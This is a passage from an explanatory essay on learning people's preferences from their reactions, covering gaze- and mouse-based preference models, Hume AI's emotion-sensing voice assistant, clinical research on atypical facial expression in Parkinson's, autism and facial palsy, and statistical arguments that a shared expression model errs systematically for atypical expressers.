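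Reward models given only the question and the two answers predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time, close to chance. Chang and colleagues attributed this to the quality of the answers, which had few errors that a newcomer to the topic would spot. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 64% accuracy when gaze and mouse-movement features were added. Removing the mouse data lowered accuracy more than removing the gaze data.

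The 64% is probably a little high. Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the parts they later used for testing, which tends to inflate results. With every feature included, the same method scored 61%. The improvement over text is probably real but modest.

The forest learned that people tend to spend longer on the answer they like and to read further into it. That seems fine as an expression model for the average worker, but the workers did not all read the same way. Chang and colleagues grouped their gaze paths by similarity and found that some workers went straight through an answer, quickly or slowly, and then stopped to judge it. Others read up to a point and went back over what they had already seen, and some barely read the answer at all. Rereading a muddled paragraph adds to the time spent on an answer just as enjoying a good one does.

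Despite such variety, the forest did no better when Chang and colleagues added features for user identity. It either made no use of them or did worse with them, so the researchers left them out. That doesn't show that individual style is unimportant, because the features covered only the five most active workers and carried almost no information about everyone else. To gain anything from them, the forest would also have had to learn rules such as "for this worker, a long look means dislike", and 695 comparisons spread over 59 people average about a dozen each, which is very little to learn a person's habits from.

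Chang and colleagues then trained eight small language models to prefer the answers that the forest had marked as preferred. An AI judge scored the models on a ten-point scale. Training raised their scores by 0.35 points when the forest's guesses were based mainly on mouse movement and by 0.12 when they were based on text alone. A wrong guess about one worker can therefore affect other people, because it becomes a small part of the training of a model they may use.

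### A voice assistant that optimises for satisfaction

Hume AI, a New York company that measures emotional expression, has been unusually open about wanting to learn from people's reactions. In March 2024 it launched its Empathic Voice Interface, or EVI, a voice assistant that adjusts its words and tone to the user's emotional expressions. The company's founder, Alan Cowen, presented EVI as an alternative to AI guided by ratings and instructions. He said it would learn "directly from proxies of human happiness" and update its knowledge "with every new person it talks to". On an early product page, Hume AI said that EVI improved itself by learning from users' reactions, "optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". By the second version, the company attributed this optimisation to "reinforcement learning for human expression".

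It is hard to say how literally to take this. Contrary Research's *Hume AI*, a profile for investors, describes the technique as tuning a model's output towards the qualities people prefer in a voice. That would mean learning which voices people like in general, which is quite different from inferring what a particular caller wants from a particular sigh. Cowen's words suggest something closer to inferring what an individual caller wants, but none of these descriptions comes with an experiment that would settle which is right.

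In January 2026 Hume AI (2026) announced a new chief executive, Cowen's move to Google, a non-exclusive licence of some of its technology to Google, and a growing business in voice data and evaluation for other AI laboratories. In April the company still offered EVI as an assistant that responds to emotions in real time, but its *Empathic Voice Interface* page no longer included the claims about learning from reactions and optimising for satisfaction. In June it closed the older version of its service for measuring expressions, while EVI remained in its *Hume API* documentation. As of late November it was marketing a new measurement service, which it recommends for uses that include guiding a voice agent's next response, tone or pace. It also offers the scores for preparing training data, so a customer could still build a system that learns from them.

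In the *Expression Measurement API FAQ*, for a service that closed in June, Hume AI explained that a score reflects how likely an "average human perceiver" would be to use a given emotion word for the expression, and that the scores are "not a direct readout" of what someone is experiencing. If the average perceiver takes a person's flat voice for boredom, a perfectly accurate boredom score will therefore be high, whether or not the person is bored. Hume also suggested in the FAQ that developers of an AI tutor, for example, could fine-tune it directly on expression measures that predict students' performance and well-being.

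Most people's voice assistants may not yet infer what users want from how they speak. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four leading systems, one from OpenAI, one from Google and two from Alibaba, on tasks in which words and delivery both carried meaning. All four acted on the words, ending calls with crying callers who insisted that nothing was wrong. Ignoring delivery gives flat-voiced users some protection from being misread, but it also means that a system can miss a caller's distress. A developer who sets out to fix this will need an expression model, which could misread flat-voiced users.

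### What gets fitted to the individual

Each of the three research teams made some adjustment for differences between individuals.

| System | Shared by everyone | Adjusted for the individual |
|---|---|---|
| EMPATHIC | One network from facial features to rewards | Head position, measured against the person's own running average |
| Facial feedback in TAMER | A network trained on other people's faces | Face shape, warped onto an average frontal face |
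| IFLLM | One random forest from gaze and mouse to preference | Webcam eye tracking, recalibrated at each session |
| Hume's expression scores | Models trained on many people's ratings of expressions | Optional custom models, which customers fit to an application |

For the three research systems, the right-hand column covers only measurement. Recalibrating the webcam establishes where a worker is looking, but not what a long look from that worker means. Similarly, correcting for head position doesn't establish what a particular person's nod means.

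IFLLM goes one step further, almost by accident, because many of its features are relative, such as the time spent on the left answer minus the time spent on the right, or each answer's share of the total. A slow reader is slow on both answers, so the effect largely cancels out and the forest needs no separate model of that person's pace. But if a worker lingers over the answer they like less, trying to work out what is wrong with it, the difference still indicates the wrong answer, even though it accounts for their pace.

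## How people's expressions differ from the assumed pattern

A reader who lingers over the answer they like less breaks one assumption of a shared expression model. Psychologists and clinicians have described many other mismatches, mostly in faces, and most fall into five kinds. People may move less than the model assumes, have a resting face that looks like an emotion, show a feeling with different movements, react at an unusual speed, or make nearly the same movements for different feelings. Any of these can mislead a preference learner, but some still leave information in the reaction.

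### Five departures

Parkinson's disease, which slows and stiffens movement, often reduces people's range of expression. Doctors call this facial masking. In *Problems with Facial Mimicry Might Contribute to Emotion Recognition Impairment*, Simons and colleagues played amusing videos to people with Parkinson's and to a healthy comparison group. Both groups reported similar amusement, but the people with Parkinson's showed significantly less of it.

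Simons and colleagues also gave people a surprise gift at the end of a study. *Social Symptoms of Parkinson's Disease* reports that 73% of those with Parkinson's smiled, compared with 84% of the healthy group. Only 36% of those with Parkinson's smiled in a way that wrinkled the corners of their eyes, which researchers often treat as the sign of a genuine smile. A system that counted only such smiles would have missed nearly two thirds of the people with Parkinson's, even though most people are pleased to get a gift.

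A resting face can look like an emotion. *Objectifying Facial Expressivity Assessment of Parkinson's Patients* describes one patient whose facial movements were weak and another who could not relax the facial muscles, so that the face stayed highly active even in a neutral state. Software that compares the second patient's face with an average neutral face would detect an expression even at rest. A still face can mislead people too. *Mapping spontaneous facial expression in people with Parkinson's disease* explains that the more severe the masking, the more peers and clinicians see a person as depressed, apathetic, anxious or bored, whatever the person is actually like.

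Some people's faces move differently from the assumed pattern when they express a feeling. Facial palsy is a weakness or paralysis of the facial muscles, and roughly 20–30% of patients never fully recover. They continue to have synkinesis, in which trying to make one movement sets off another. *Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Symmetry and Emotions in Facial Palsy Patients* (Müller, Zeier and colleagues, 2025) describes how an overactive muscle on the affected side can pull down that corner of the mouth during a smile. A model that treats a lowered corner as a sign of sadness would mistake happiness for sadness. People also attribute negative emotions to patients with facial palsy, even when the patients are smiling, according to *Facial Emotion Recognition in Patients with Post-Paralytic Facial Synkinesis*.

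The timing of expressions can also be unusual. In *Hidden social and emotional competencies in autism spectrum disorders*, researchers tracked 68 points on the faces of autistic and non-autistic people who made expressions on command. The autistic participants made the expected movements, but with different ranges of speed and intensity. The researchers suspect that observers miss these expressions because they are used to other speeds. A slow smile could fall outside the two seconds of video that Li and colleagues took around each key press.

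Finally, a person's expressions for different feelings can overlap. Keating, Sowden‐Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatching Expressions*, found this in people with *alexithymia*, or difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. These people tended to smile more than others did when posing anger while speaking, and to turn their mouths down more when posing happiness.

We can use the earlier music assistant example to show how much information each departure from the assumed pattern leaves for the learner. Suppose songs come in random order and every listener likes half of them. The figures are again invented.

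| Listener | Smiles recorded during liked songs | Smiles recorded during disliked songs | True likelihood ratio of a smile | What would recover the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the shared model | 60% | 20% | 3 | Nothing needed |
| Smaller range | 6% | 2% | 3 | Detecting fainter smiles |
| Resting face looks like a smile | 100% | 100% | 1 | Measuring change from the resting face |
| Different mapping (percentages swapped) | 20% | 60% | 1/3 | Knowing that the mapping is reversed |
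| Smiles one song late | 40% | 40% | 1 | Matching each smile to the previous song |
| Overlapping expressions | 40% | 40% | 1 | Nothing in the smiles themselves |

Three of these listeners have a likelihood ratio of 1, so their recorded smiles don't help the assistant tell which songs they like. Two of them still express plenty of information, but the software loses it by measuring from the wrong baseline or assigning the smile to the wrong song. Only the listener with overlapping expressions has smiles that are uninformative in themselves, and a sigh or a tap of the foot might still help the assistant.

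The listener with the smaller range is a less obvious case. A smile from this person is as informative as the shared model assumes, but a missing smile tells the assistant almost nothing. The true ratio for a missing smile is 94% divided by 98%, or 0.96, while the assistant uses one half. Nearly all the errors about this listener therefore come from treating a still face as a sign of dislike.

Real cases are less tidy than the table. A completely paralyzed face does not move, so it contains no information. A different mapping is useful only if the person follows it consistently, and nobody can correct for a delay that varies unpredictably from one song to the next. Keating and colleagues distinguish *precision*, how consistently a person expresses the same emotion, from *differentiation*, how much their expressions differ between emotions. Someone with very low precision or differentiation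 would be hard to read even for a system that had plenty of data about them.

### Posed happiness, anger and sadness

Much of the research on unusual expression concerns autism, a neurodevelopmental condition that affects communication and social interaction. In one of the most detailed studies, Keating and colleagues compared 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults of similar age, sex and IQ. Each participant posed happiness, anger and sadness 16 times in silence, in response to a series of beeps, and 16 times while saying "my name is Jo and I'm a scientist".

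An iPhone projected more than 30,000 invisible dots onto each participant's face, and software turned the resulting image into scores from 0 to 1 for movements such as lowering the left eyebrow. Because faces differ in shape, the researchers transferred everyone's movements to the same computer-generated face before measuring how smoothly each part moved.

The groups differed most in how they expressed happiness. At the peak of the silent expressions, they differed on 20 of 44 movements for happiness, two for anger and one for sadness. The autistic participants had smaller smiles, raised their cheeks less and narrowed their eyes less. They expressed anger more with the mouth and less with the eyebrows. All these differences remained after the researchers took alexithymia into account.

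Some movements were larger in autistic faces than in non-autistic ones, some were smaller, and many were the same, so autistic faces did not generally move less. While participants were speaking, several of the differences in expressions of happiness appeared mainly at the start of the sentence, or at the start and end. A system's output for the same person could therefore vary depending on which second of video it used.

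Keating and colleagues warn against concluding that the autistic participants' smiles were less sincere. The rule that genuine smiles involve the eyes comes from research on non-autistic people, and an autistic person's genuine smile may involve the eyes less. An expression model that uses this rule to filter out polite smiles could also filter out an autistic user's genuine ones.

The overlap between happy and angry faces seemed to come from alexithymia rather than autism. On a questionnaire that scores alexithymia from 20 to 100, the autistic group averaged 62 and the non-autistic group 43, so a study that measured only autism could easily confuse the two. In a random forest analysis by Keating and colleagues, alexithymia helped predict how distinct a person's happy and angry faces were, both in silence and in speech, but autism did not. The analysis was exploratory, prompted by patterns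 already seen in the same data, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, a non-autistic person with alexithymia could be harder to read than an autistic person without it.

The expressions in this study were posed, which seriously limits how well the findings apply to preference learners. Participants imagined an emotion as strongly as they could and then displayed it as clearly as possible, whereas a preference learner mostly observes people who are not trying to display anything. Keating and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may differ more in how they pose than in how they react. They cite an experiment by Faso, Sasson and Pinkham in which observers found autistic people's happy expressions harder to recognise only when posed.

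### The same feelings, read differently

Pinkham and Sasson later worked on a study that came closer to everyday expression. In *Discrepancies between feeling and expressing*, Foster, Dunn and colleagues (2026) filmed 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults as they described events from their own lives that had made them mildly or strongly happy, sad or angry. Participants also rated how strongly they felt the emotion during filming. The two groups gave comparable ratings, so a difference in feeling is unlikely to explain differences in how others saw them.

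Foster and colleagues then showed short, silent clips to 379 non-autistic observers, who named the emotion and rated its intensity. The observers recognised happiness better in the non-autistic participants, and sadness and anger better in the autistic ones. They also rated the autistic participants' sadness and anger as more intense. Half of the observers knew which participants were autistic, but this made little difference.

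The researchers also ran the recordings through iMotions, a commercial package that classifies expressions as positive, neutral or negative. It was more likely to label a mild expression neutral if the person was autistic and positive if they were not. The human observers, by contrast, tended to see more emotion in the autistic faces.

Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. The observers rated the strength of expressions, and their ratings differed most for sadness and anger. The software sorted expressions into categories, and its results differed for the mild ones. The way such software works suggests another reason. *Identifying and describing subtypes of spontaneous empathic facial expression production* (Quinde-Zlibut, Munshi and colleagues, 2022) explains how AffDex, an engine used in an earlier version of iMotions, produces its scores. It estimates the likelihood of each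 facial movement, sets anything below 10% to zero, and bases a positive score on movements such as smiling and raising the cheeks. Those two movements were among the ones that were smaller in the autistic participants' posed happiness. A faint smile could fall below the cut-off and be left out of the score, even if a human viewer might notice it.

That explanation is plausible but not established. A positive label is also not always correct, since people often smile while telling a mildly sad or annoying story. Still, a preference learner that relied on these labels would tend to infer that an autistic user was indifferent to things they mildly liked.

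*Empathic Behavior and Behavioral Synchrony During Video Conversations* cites an experiment by Banire and colleagues in which Affectiva, the software behind AffDex, detected happy expressions about equally well in autistic and non-autistic children. But the video-conversation study itself identified four participants with extreme amounts of unusable facial data, and three of them were autistic. These numbers are tiny, but if researchers exclude the people whose faces the software tracks worst, they will overestimate how equally it works for the two groups.

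### How hard autistic expressions are to read

Brewer, Biotti and colleagues (2015), in *Can Neurotypical Individuals Read Autistic Facial Expressions?*, showed people still images of expressions posed by autistic and non-autistic people. Each image appeared for 0.8 seconds, and observers chose among six emotions. They recognised the autistic expressions less well overall, but the difference varied a lot by emotion. When posers had received only basic instructions, non-autistic observers correctly identified 88% of the happy expressions from non-autistic posers and 67% of those from autistic posers. They recognised sadness a little better in autistic posers (52%) than in non-autistic posers (44%).

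Autistic observers had about as much trouble with the autistic expressions as non-autistic observers did. If autistic people shared an expressive style, other autistic people should have been good at reading it. Brewer and colleagues concluded that the differences were individual. Their study had only 14 autistic and 13 non-autistic observers, but Keating and colleagues also found that expressions were more idiosyncratic in their autistic group. A second shared model for autistic people would therefore probably not solve the problem.

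Brewer later co-authored a study with contrary results, *Non-autistic adults can recognize posed autistic facial expressions* (Lampi, Brewer and colleagues, 2023). Lampi's dissertation of the same year, *Non-Autistic People Accurately Recognize Autistic People's Emotional Expressions*, describes five studies with 1,188 participants in which non-autistic people recognised posed autistic expressions better than posed non-autistic ones. Lampi argues that autistic people therefore do not have a different mental picture of what each emotion looks like, and that misunderstandings in live conversation must have another cause.

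Lampi's studies were large enough that the result is hard to dismiss, and it is evidence against any claim that autistic faces are generally unreadable. It is weaker evidence about spontaneous reactions, because someone who can make a happy face on request may not make one when a good song comes on.

Naming an emotion is also easier than following it from moment to moment. In *Do you feel me?*, non-autistic participants watched people recount emotional events and continuously tracked how strongly the narrators felt. They were less accurate with autistic narrators, mainly when the events were happy or sad. This is compatible with Foster and colleagues' finding that observers recognised autistic sadness well, because a viewer can label a whole clip "sad" without noticing when the sadness peaked. A system that has to work out which song or sentence someone reacted to needs to detect when the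 emotion occurred as well as which emotion it was.

### Variation within groups

Quinde-Zlibut and colleagues suspected that averages were hiding differences among autistic people. They cite a 2018 meta-analysis that found autistic people's expressions differ on average from non-autistic people's in quality and frequency but are largely similar in intensity and timing. Clinicians, however, describe some autistic people as having flat expressions and others as having exaggerated ones. If both descriptions are right, these differences could cancel out in an average.

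To test this, the researchers filmed 27 autistic and 57 non-autistic adults as they looked at 32 emotional photographs and rated how far their own feelings matched those of the person pictured. AffDex scored the expressiveness of each face from 0 to 100. An algorithm then sorted the people in each group into clusters with similar scores.

Both groups split into a larger, less expressive cluster and a smaller, highly expressive one, which held about 30% of each group. Among the autistic participants, 8 of 27 were in the expressive cluster, with a median score of 40, compared with 7 for the others. Among the non-autistic participants, 18 of 57 were in the expressive cluster, with a median of 26, compared with 3 for the others. Scores differed far more between the clusters within each group than between the two groups.

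When Quinde-Zlibut and colleagues compared only the larger clusters, the autistic participants were significantly *more* expressive. However, expressiveness hardly depended on whether the photograph was pleasant or unpleasant, so the extra movement did not provide clearer information. The expressive clusters were small and less stable, and looking at photographs is unlike ordinary life, so the exact proportions may not hold in other settings. The researchers did not use the software's scores for emotions such as joy, partly because they expected algorithms trained on people without autism to give results that don't apply to autistic people.

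### When the face moves very little

A still face can mislead health practitioners. Tickle-Degnen and Lyons (2004), in *Practitioners' impressions of patients with Parkinson's disease*, showed practitioners videotaped interviews with patients and asked about the patients' personalities. Both novices and experts wrongly judged patients with more masking (reduced facial expression) to be less extraverted. Novices also judged them to be more neurotic, while experts tended to use informative cues. Masking had no such effect on judgments of conscientiousness, which were highly accurate.

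In *Behavioural cues of personality in Parkinson's disease*, Lyons, Tickle-Degnen and colleagues (2004) found that some expressive behaviours were still associated with personality in the early stages of the disease, even after allowing for its severity. This suggests that masking leaves some useful information behind, but the evidence is indirect because personality is not the same as liking a song.

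Parkinson's seems to affect spontaneous expressions more than deliberate ones, because it damages the brain circuit that controls habitual movement. Someone with the disease might therefore smile well when a setup screen asks them to but show nothing while enjoying a film. The experiment by Faso and colleagues suggests the reverse for autistic people, whose happy expressions were harder to recognise only when they posed. Testing a system on posed faces could exaggerate the problem for autistic users and hide it for users with Parkinson's. Many people with Parkinson's don't have a masked face. *Facial muscle movements in patients with Parkinson's disease undergoing phonation tests* puts the proportion who do at about 39–65%.

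Moebius syndrome is a rare condition, present from birth, that causes facial paralysis and limits sideways eye movement. When the paralysis is severe, a camera may detect almost no facial movement, even though the person may be expressing plenty in other ways. *Compensatory Expressive Behavior for Facial Paralysis* (Bogart, Tickle-Degnen and Ambady, 2012) compared people born with facial paralysis to people who acquired it later. Those born with it used more compensatory expression, such as gestures and tone of voice, possibly because they had had their whole lives to adapt.

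In The Conversation's *Facial expressions are key to first impressions*, Bogart, a psychologist who has Moebius syndrome, describes an experiment in which viewers rated people with facial paralysis as happier and more sociable if they used a lot of compensatory expression. This held however severe the paralysis was. Two people with equally still faces can therefore differ greatly in how much they express, and a system that analyzes only the face would treat them alike.

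Commercial emotion software has had little testing on faces that do not follow the assumed pattern. Müller and colleagues used one package, FaceReader, with 11 patients who had overactive or involuntary muscle movements after facial palsy. They recorded the patients before botulinum toxin injections and again three weeks later. The injections made the patients' faces more symmetrical during movement, and the patients reported better social well-being, but FaceReader's scores did not change significantly for happiness or any of the six other emotions.

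Müller and colleagues think this happened because FaceReader calculates emotion scores from muscle activity, which the injections reduce. A face could look more balanced to other people without scoring higher for happiness. The study had only eleven patients and no control group, so it can't rule out a real change in the scores. But the suggested mechanism applies to any system that equates more muscle activity with more feeling.

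### Microsoft's video-calling prototype

*Lessons Learned in Designing AI for Autistic Adults* (Begel, Tang and colleagues, 2020) describes a video-calling tool, built by Microsoft researchers, that showed autistic users an emotion model's readings of their own faces. Its "Expressiveness Mirror" showed how a non-autistic person might interpret their expressions, using six emojis for basic emotions, with scores averaged over five seconds, and a bar for overall expressiveness.

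Early reactions to the tool were enthusiastic. Five autistic adults watched recorded conversations between non-autistic actors, with a designer choosing the symbols by hand, and one said they wanted the tool "1000%". The researchers then built a working version and planned a study with 21 autistic participants, but after seven sessions the feedback was so negative that they cancelled the second week.

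Participants found the tool inaccurate. "Happy was lighting up all the time," one said, and another noticed happy and sad appearing together. One complained that the tool confused passion with happiness. Participants also wanted it to detect states such as stress, anxiety and confusion, which it had no symbols for.

Begel and colleagues had too little data from autistic people to train their model, so they used faces and ratings from people they presumed were non-autistic. To avoid misleading users, they presented the output as another person's likely interpretation. But users took it as a report of their true emotions, and some began to doubt their understanding of their own feelings. Users who doubt themselves in this way might not correct a preference learner that misreads them, especially if they have alexithymia and were already unsure what they felt.

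The study doesn't show how much of the inaccuracy was specific to autistic faces. A non-autistic tester had earlier praised the tool's accuracy, but a person was secretly operating it in that test, so the praise is not evidence about the working model, which might have annoyed non-autistic users just as much. The tool's constant "happy" label also errs in the opposite direction from the neutral labels that Foster and colleagues found, so raising every autistic user's happiness score would not fix both systems.

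### Voice, gaze and reading time

There is much less evidence on reactions other than facial expressions. For the voice, the best evidence comes from Parkinson's disease, which can weaken speech, make it hoarse and alter its *prosody*, or rhythm and melody. Tickle-Degnen and Lyons describe the "expressive mask" as covering face, body and voice together. If a system with a camera and a microphone treats a still face and a flat voice as two independent signs of boredom, it will become too confident that the person is bored, because both may have the same physical cause. For someone with facial paralysis who puts extra expression into the voice, however, the microphone may be the better source. These studies examine speech and the impressions it makes on listeners, and they don't measure how well software infers what such speakers want.

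Gaze can also be misread. A person with Moebius syndrome may not be able to look to the side without turning their head, which could confuse a webcam that estimates gaze from the eyes. Oregon State University says Bogart's research could help teachers avoid assuming that a student with an unresponsive face isn't paying attention. Keating and colleagues cite several studies in which autistic people looked more at the mouth and less at the eyes when recognising expressions. An engagement score based on eye contact would therefore tend to rate autistic users as less interested than they are, though this is an inference from where people look on a face, not the result of testing such a score.

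Reading time is the least studied of the three, and there seems to be no good evidence on whether disabled readers spend longer on text they like, as the average worker in Chang and colleagues' study did. Someone with dyslexia may spend longest on the paragraph with the hardest words, and a screen reader can read a page at a steady pace whether or not the user is enjoying it. Mouse movements are no easier to interpret, because Parkinson's affects the speed and coordination of hand movements as well as facial ones. A slow, hesitant cursor could be a sign of interest, indecision or a stiff wrist, and researchers have hardly begun to check whether a model can distinguish between them.

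## Why the error is systematic and can grow with more data

Any system that interprets reactions will make some random errors. A listener may laugh at a friend's joke during a bad song, or frown at the sun during a good one, but the resulting errors mostly cancel out over many songs. A systematic error keeps favouring the same wrong conclusion. If a preference learner takes someone's relaxed face for boredom, it will be far more certain that the songs bore that person after seeing the face a hundred times than after ten.

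The argument that a shared expression model causes systematic errors has four premises:

1. The learner interprets everyone's reactions with the same expression model.
2. Some people's reactions follow a different pattern.
3. For some of these people, the difference is large enough that their reactions count, on average, as evidence for the wrong value.
4. Nothing else corrects the mistake.

If all four hold for someone, more reactions will tend to make the learner both more confident and more wrong.

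The research systems described earlier used one mapping for everyone, though designers don't have to do this. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025), an interview study of people who build human-like AI, found that they often defaulted to neurotypical social conventions when trying to make a system friendly. This finding is about how systems present themselves rather than how they read users, so it only suggests that designers may overlook other styles of expression.

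The clinical evidence leaves little doubt that people's reactions follow different patterns, and people without a diagnosis also vary. *Experimenting with Affective Computing Models in Video Interviews with Spanish-speaking Older Adults* (2025) found that smile intensity varied substantially between people. The other two premises are less obvious, and the third depends on the numbers.

### Twenty reactions from User A

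Suppose the music assistant sorts each reaction into a smile, a neutral face or a frown. The table shows the assistant's shared expression model and the real percentages for two users. All figures are invented.

| | Smile | Neutral face | Frown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model: likes the music | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Shared model: dislikes it | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| User A likes the music | 15% | 80% | 5% |
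| User A dislikes it | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| User B likes the music | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| User B dislikes it | 5% | 35% | 60% |

User A likes jazz. Over twenty jazz songs, A smiles 3 times, keeps a neutral face 16 times and frowns once. These counts match A's percentages exactly, so chance has not skewed the sample. The assistant starts from even odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each reaction.

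| Reaction | Count | Ratio the assistant uses | Combined effect on the odds | User A's true ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 3 | 6 | × 216 | 3 |
| Neutral face | 16 | 0.6 | × 0.00028 | 1 |
| Frown | 1 | 0.25 | × 0.25 | 1/3 |

The odds come to about 0.015, so the assistant puts the probability that A likes jazz at 1.5%. With A's true ratios, the same reactions would have given 90%.

The harm came from the neutral faces. Each one cut the odds by 40%, even though A looks neutral just as often when the music is bad as when it is good. The assistant also gave the smiles too much weight, but this did no harm because they moved the odds in the right direction.

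When a listener fits the shared model, the assistant's errors are random and shrink with more data. If this listener likes jazz, the assistant has a 40% chance of leaning the wrong way after one song, because four in ten of the listener's reactions are not smiles. After twenty songs, the chance is well below 1%. For User A, the chance of leaning the wrong way is 85% after one song, still about 85% after twenty, and about 99% after a hundred.

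Being somewhat unusual is not enough to cause this. Suppose another listener frowns at 5% of the songs they like, as A does, but smiles more often. If they smile at more than about 24% of those songs, their reactions favour the right answer on average. The shared model expects 60%, so the assistant can still reach the right answer despite a large mismatch, but more slowly.

User B's case is worse because, when B likes the music, B smiles, frowns and stays neutral exactly as often as the shared model predicts for someone who dislikes it. Twenty typical reactions (2 smiles, 10 neutral faces and 8 frowns) put the odds at about 300,000 to one against B liking it. Even after watching B enjoy jazz for years, the assistant could not distinguish B's reactions from those of a typical listener who dislikes it.

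### Smiling when uncomfortable, and reading fast

A preference learner can also make the opposite mistake, as with the listener who smiled at bad songs out of embarrassment. In *Affect-Sensitive Computing and Autism*, Welch, Lahiri and Sarkar (2011) warned that face-reading software for autistic children would have to allow for expressions such as smiling under mild pain.

Suppose User C smiles when uncomfortable. During music that C dislikes, C smiles half the time, looks neutral 40% of the time and frowns 10% of the time. After ten such songs, with 5 smiles, 4 neutral faces and 1 frown, the assistant is 99.6% sure that C likes the music. C then has to listen to more and more bad songs, whereas User A only misses some good ones.

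A preference learner can mistake fast reading for a lack of interest in the same way. A news app might assume that people spend more than a minute on 70% of the articles that interest them and on 30% of the others. One user reads fast and spends that long on only 20% of the interesting articles and 10% of the rest. After this user reads ten articles on a topic they follow closely, the app has recorded two long visits and eight short ones. Starting from even odds, it calculates a 0.6% probability that the topic interests them. The user rarely spends more than a minute on any article, but the app counts each short visit as evidence of a lack of interest.

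### Where the belief ends up

We can predict the learner's eventual conclusion without simulating every reaction. The prediction uses *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p is the real probability of each reaction and q is the probability that the model predicts, then

D(p‖q) = the sum over all reactions of p × ln(p/q)

The divergence is zero if the prediction is exactly right and grows as the prediction gets worse. Swapping p and q can change the result, so the divergence is not an ordinary distance.

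With enough data, the learner settles on the value whose predicted reactions diverge least from the person's real ones. In the classic paper *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) proved that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian learner with a wrong model eventually confines its belief to a particular set of possibilities. That set depends on the model, the possibilities the learner considered at the start, and the real source of the data. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) extended this kind of result to much more flexible models and showed that belief concentrates near the possibilities with the smallest divergence.

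In the music example, the assistant considers only two possibilities. (For music C likes, the table assumes 20% smiles, 70% neutral faces and 10% frowns.)

| Person and true feeling | Divergence from the model's "likes" | Divergence from the model's "dislikes" | Eventual belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the model, likes it | 0 | 0.78 | Likes (right) |
| User A, likes it | 0.54 | 0.33 | Dislikes (wrong) |
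| User A, dislikes it | 0.72 | 0.19 | Dislikes (right) |
| User B, likes it | 0.63 | 0 | Dislikes (wrong) |
| User B, dislikes it | 1.00 | 0.08 | Dislikes (right) |
| User C, likes it | 0.37 | 0.24 | Dislikes (wrong) |
| User C, dislikes it | 0.02 | 0.58 | Likes (wrong) |

The difference between the two divergences is the average evidence in each reaction. For User A's jazz, it is 0.54 − 0.33 = 0.21 in favour of dislike, so a typical reaction multiplies the odds of liking by e^−0.21, or 0.81. Twenty such reactions give the earlier figure of 1.5%.

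The learner picks the closest available answer even if none is close. User A's real pattern fits both of the assistant's options poorly, whereas the way User B shows enjoyment matches "dislikes" perfectly, so the learner can be wrong even when the fit is perfect. More data can only help it choose among the explanations it already considers, which don't include "likes jazz but rarely smiles".

Berk also showed that belief may never settle. A listener exactly at the 24% threshold provides equal evidence for both answers on average, so the assistant's belief would keep swinging between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other as chance produced runs of smiles or neutral faces. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) gives an example in which several explanations are tied as the closest, and an arbitrarily small error in the model changes which of them the learner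 ends up believing.

The calculation assumes that a person's percentages stay the same and that each reaction is separate evidence. Real reactions fit these assumptions less well. A camera recording thirty frames a second may capture the same neutral expression hundreds of times during one song. If the software counts every frame as new evidence, its estimate can become certain within that song.

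### How much a wrong model matters

User A would have been better off if the assistant had ignored their face and stayed at 50%. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same problem with deliberate actions. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, then had a learner infer what these people wanted while assuming they were rational apart from random noise. The learner's inferences could be worse than its starting belief.

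In one example, a person heads for a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a bigger one. The learner assumes that the person considered both, and concludes that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much to them as the other, or more. In simulations, a learner that knew the right kind of bias but not its strength did much better in many cases than one that assumed noisy rationality.

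Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a small error in the model of a person guarantees a small error in the inferred reward. They proved one discouraging theorem and one reassuring one.

The discouraging theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, such as turning a dial. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, one can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward is badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

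A learner might see someone set a dial that runs from 0 to 1 just once, near 1, and infer that they like high settings. In fact, the person likes low settings, but the choice the learner saw happened to fall in a tiny range near the top that the person is a billion times as likely to choose as the model predicts. The range is so narrow that they still hardly ever choose a setting in it, so their overall behaviour barely differs from the model.

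Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, since the proof places the quirk at exactly the actions in the data. Their second theorem rules out such cases by assuming *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, this means that as a person's liking for something increases, an action that has become less attractive to them never becomes more attractive again. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, liking chocolate even more won't make them choose vanilla. Under this assumption,

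expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person's real choices and the model's predictions

where c is a positive constant that measures how strongly the condition holds. Improving the model therefore lowers the ceiling on the error.

Their experiments fit the reassuring theorem. In simple grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, the reward error shrank as the model came closer to the simulated person's behaviour. The same happened with a model of real behaviour that they built from ten people's landings.

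But the reassurance is limited for an atypical expresser. The ceiling is low only if the model fits *that person* well, and a good average can hide a bad individual fit. Suppose 95 of 100 jazz fans match the shared model perfectly and five react like User A. The average divergence is 0.027, but it is 0.54 for each of those five. The landing experiment has a similar limitation because Hong and colleagues pooled the ten people's data into one policy.

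Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring someone's rewards from their actions. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they proved that no continuous model of behaviour, including the most popular noisy-rationality models, can guarantee that every small change in behaviour causes only a small error in the inferred rewards.

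They also looked at errors in a model's settings, such as the discount rate, which controls how much less a person values a reward if it comes later. If the learner's discount rate is even slightly off, the error in the reward it infers can be 0.5 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1, which is large enough for the inferred and true rewards to be almost unrelated. A slightly wrong model of how actions affect the world has the same consequence.

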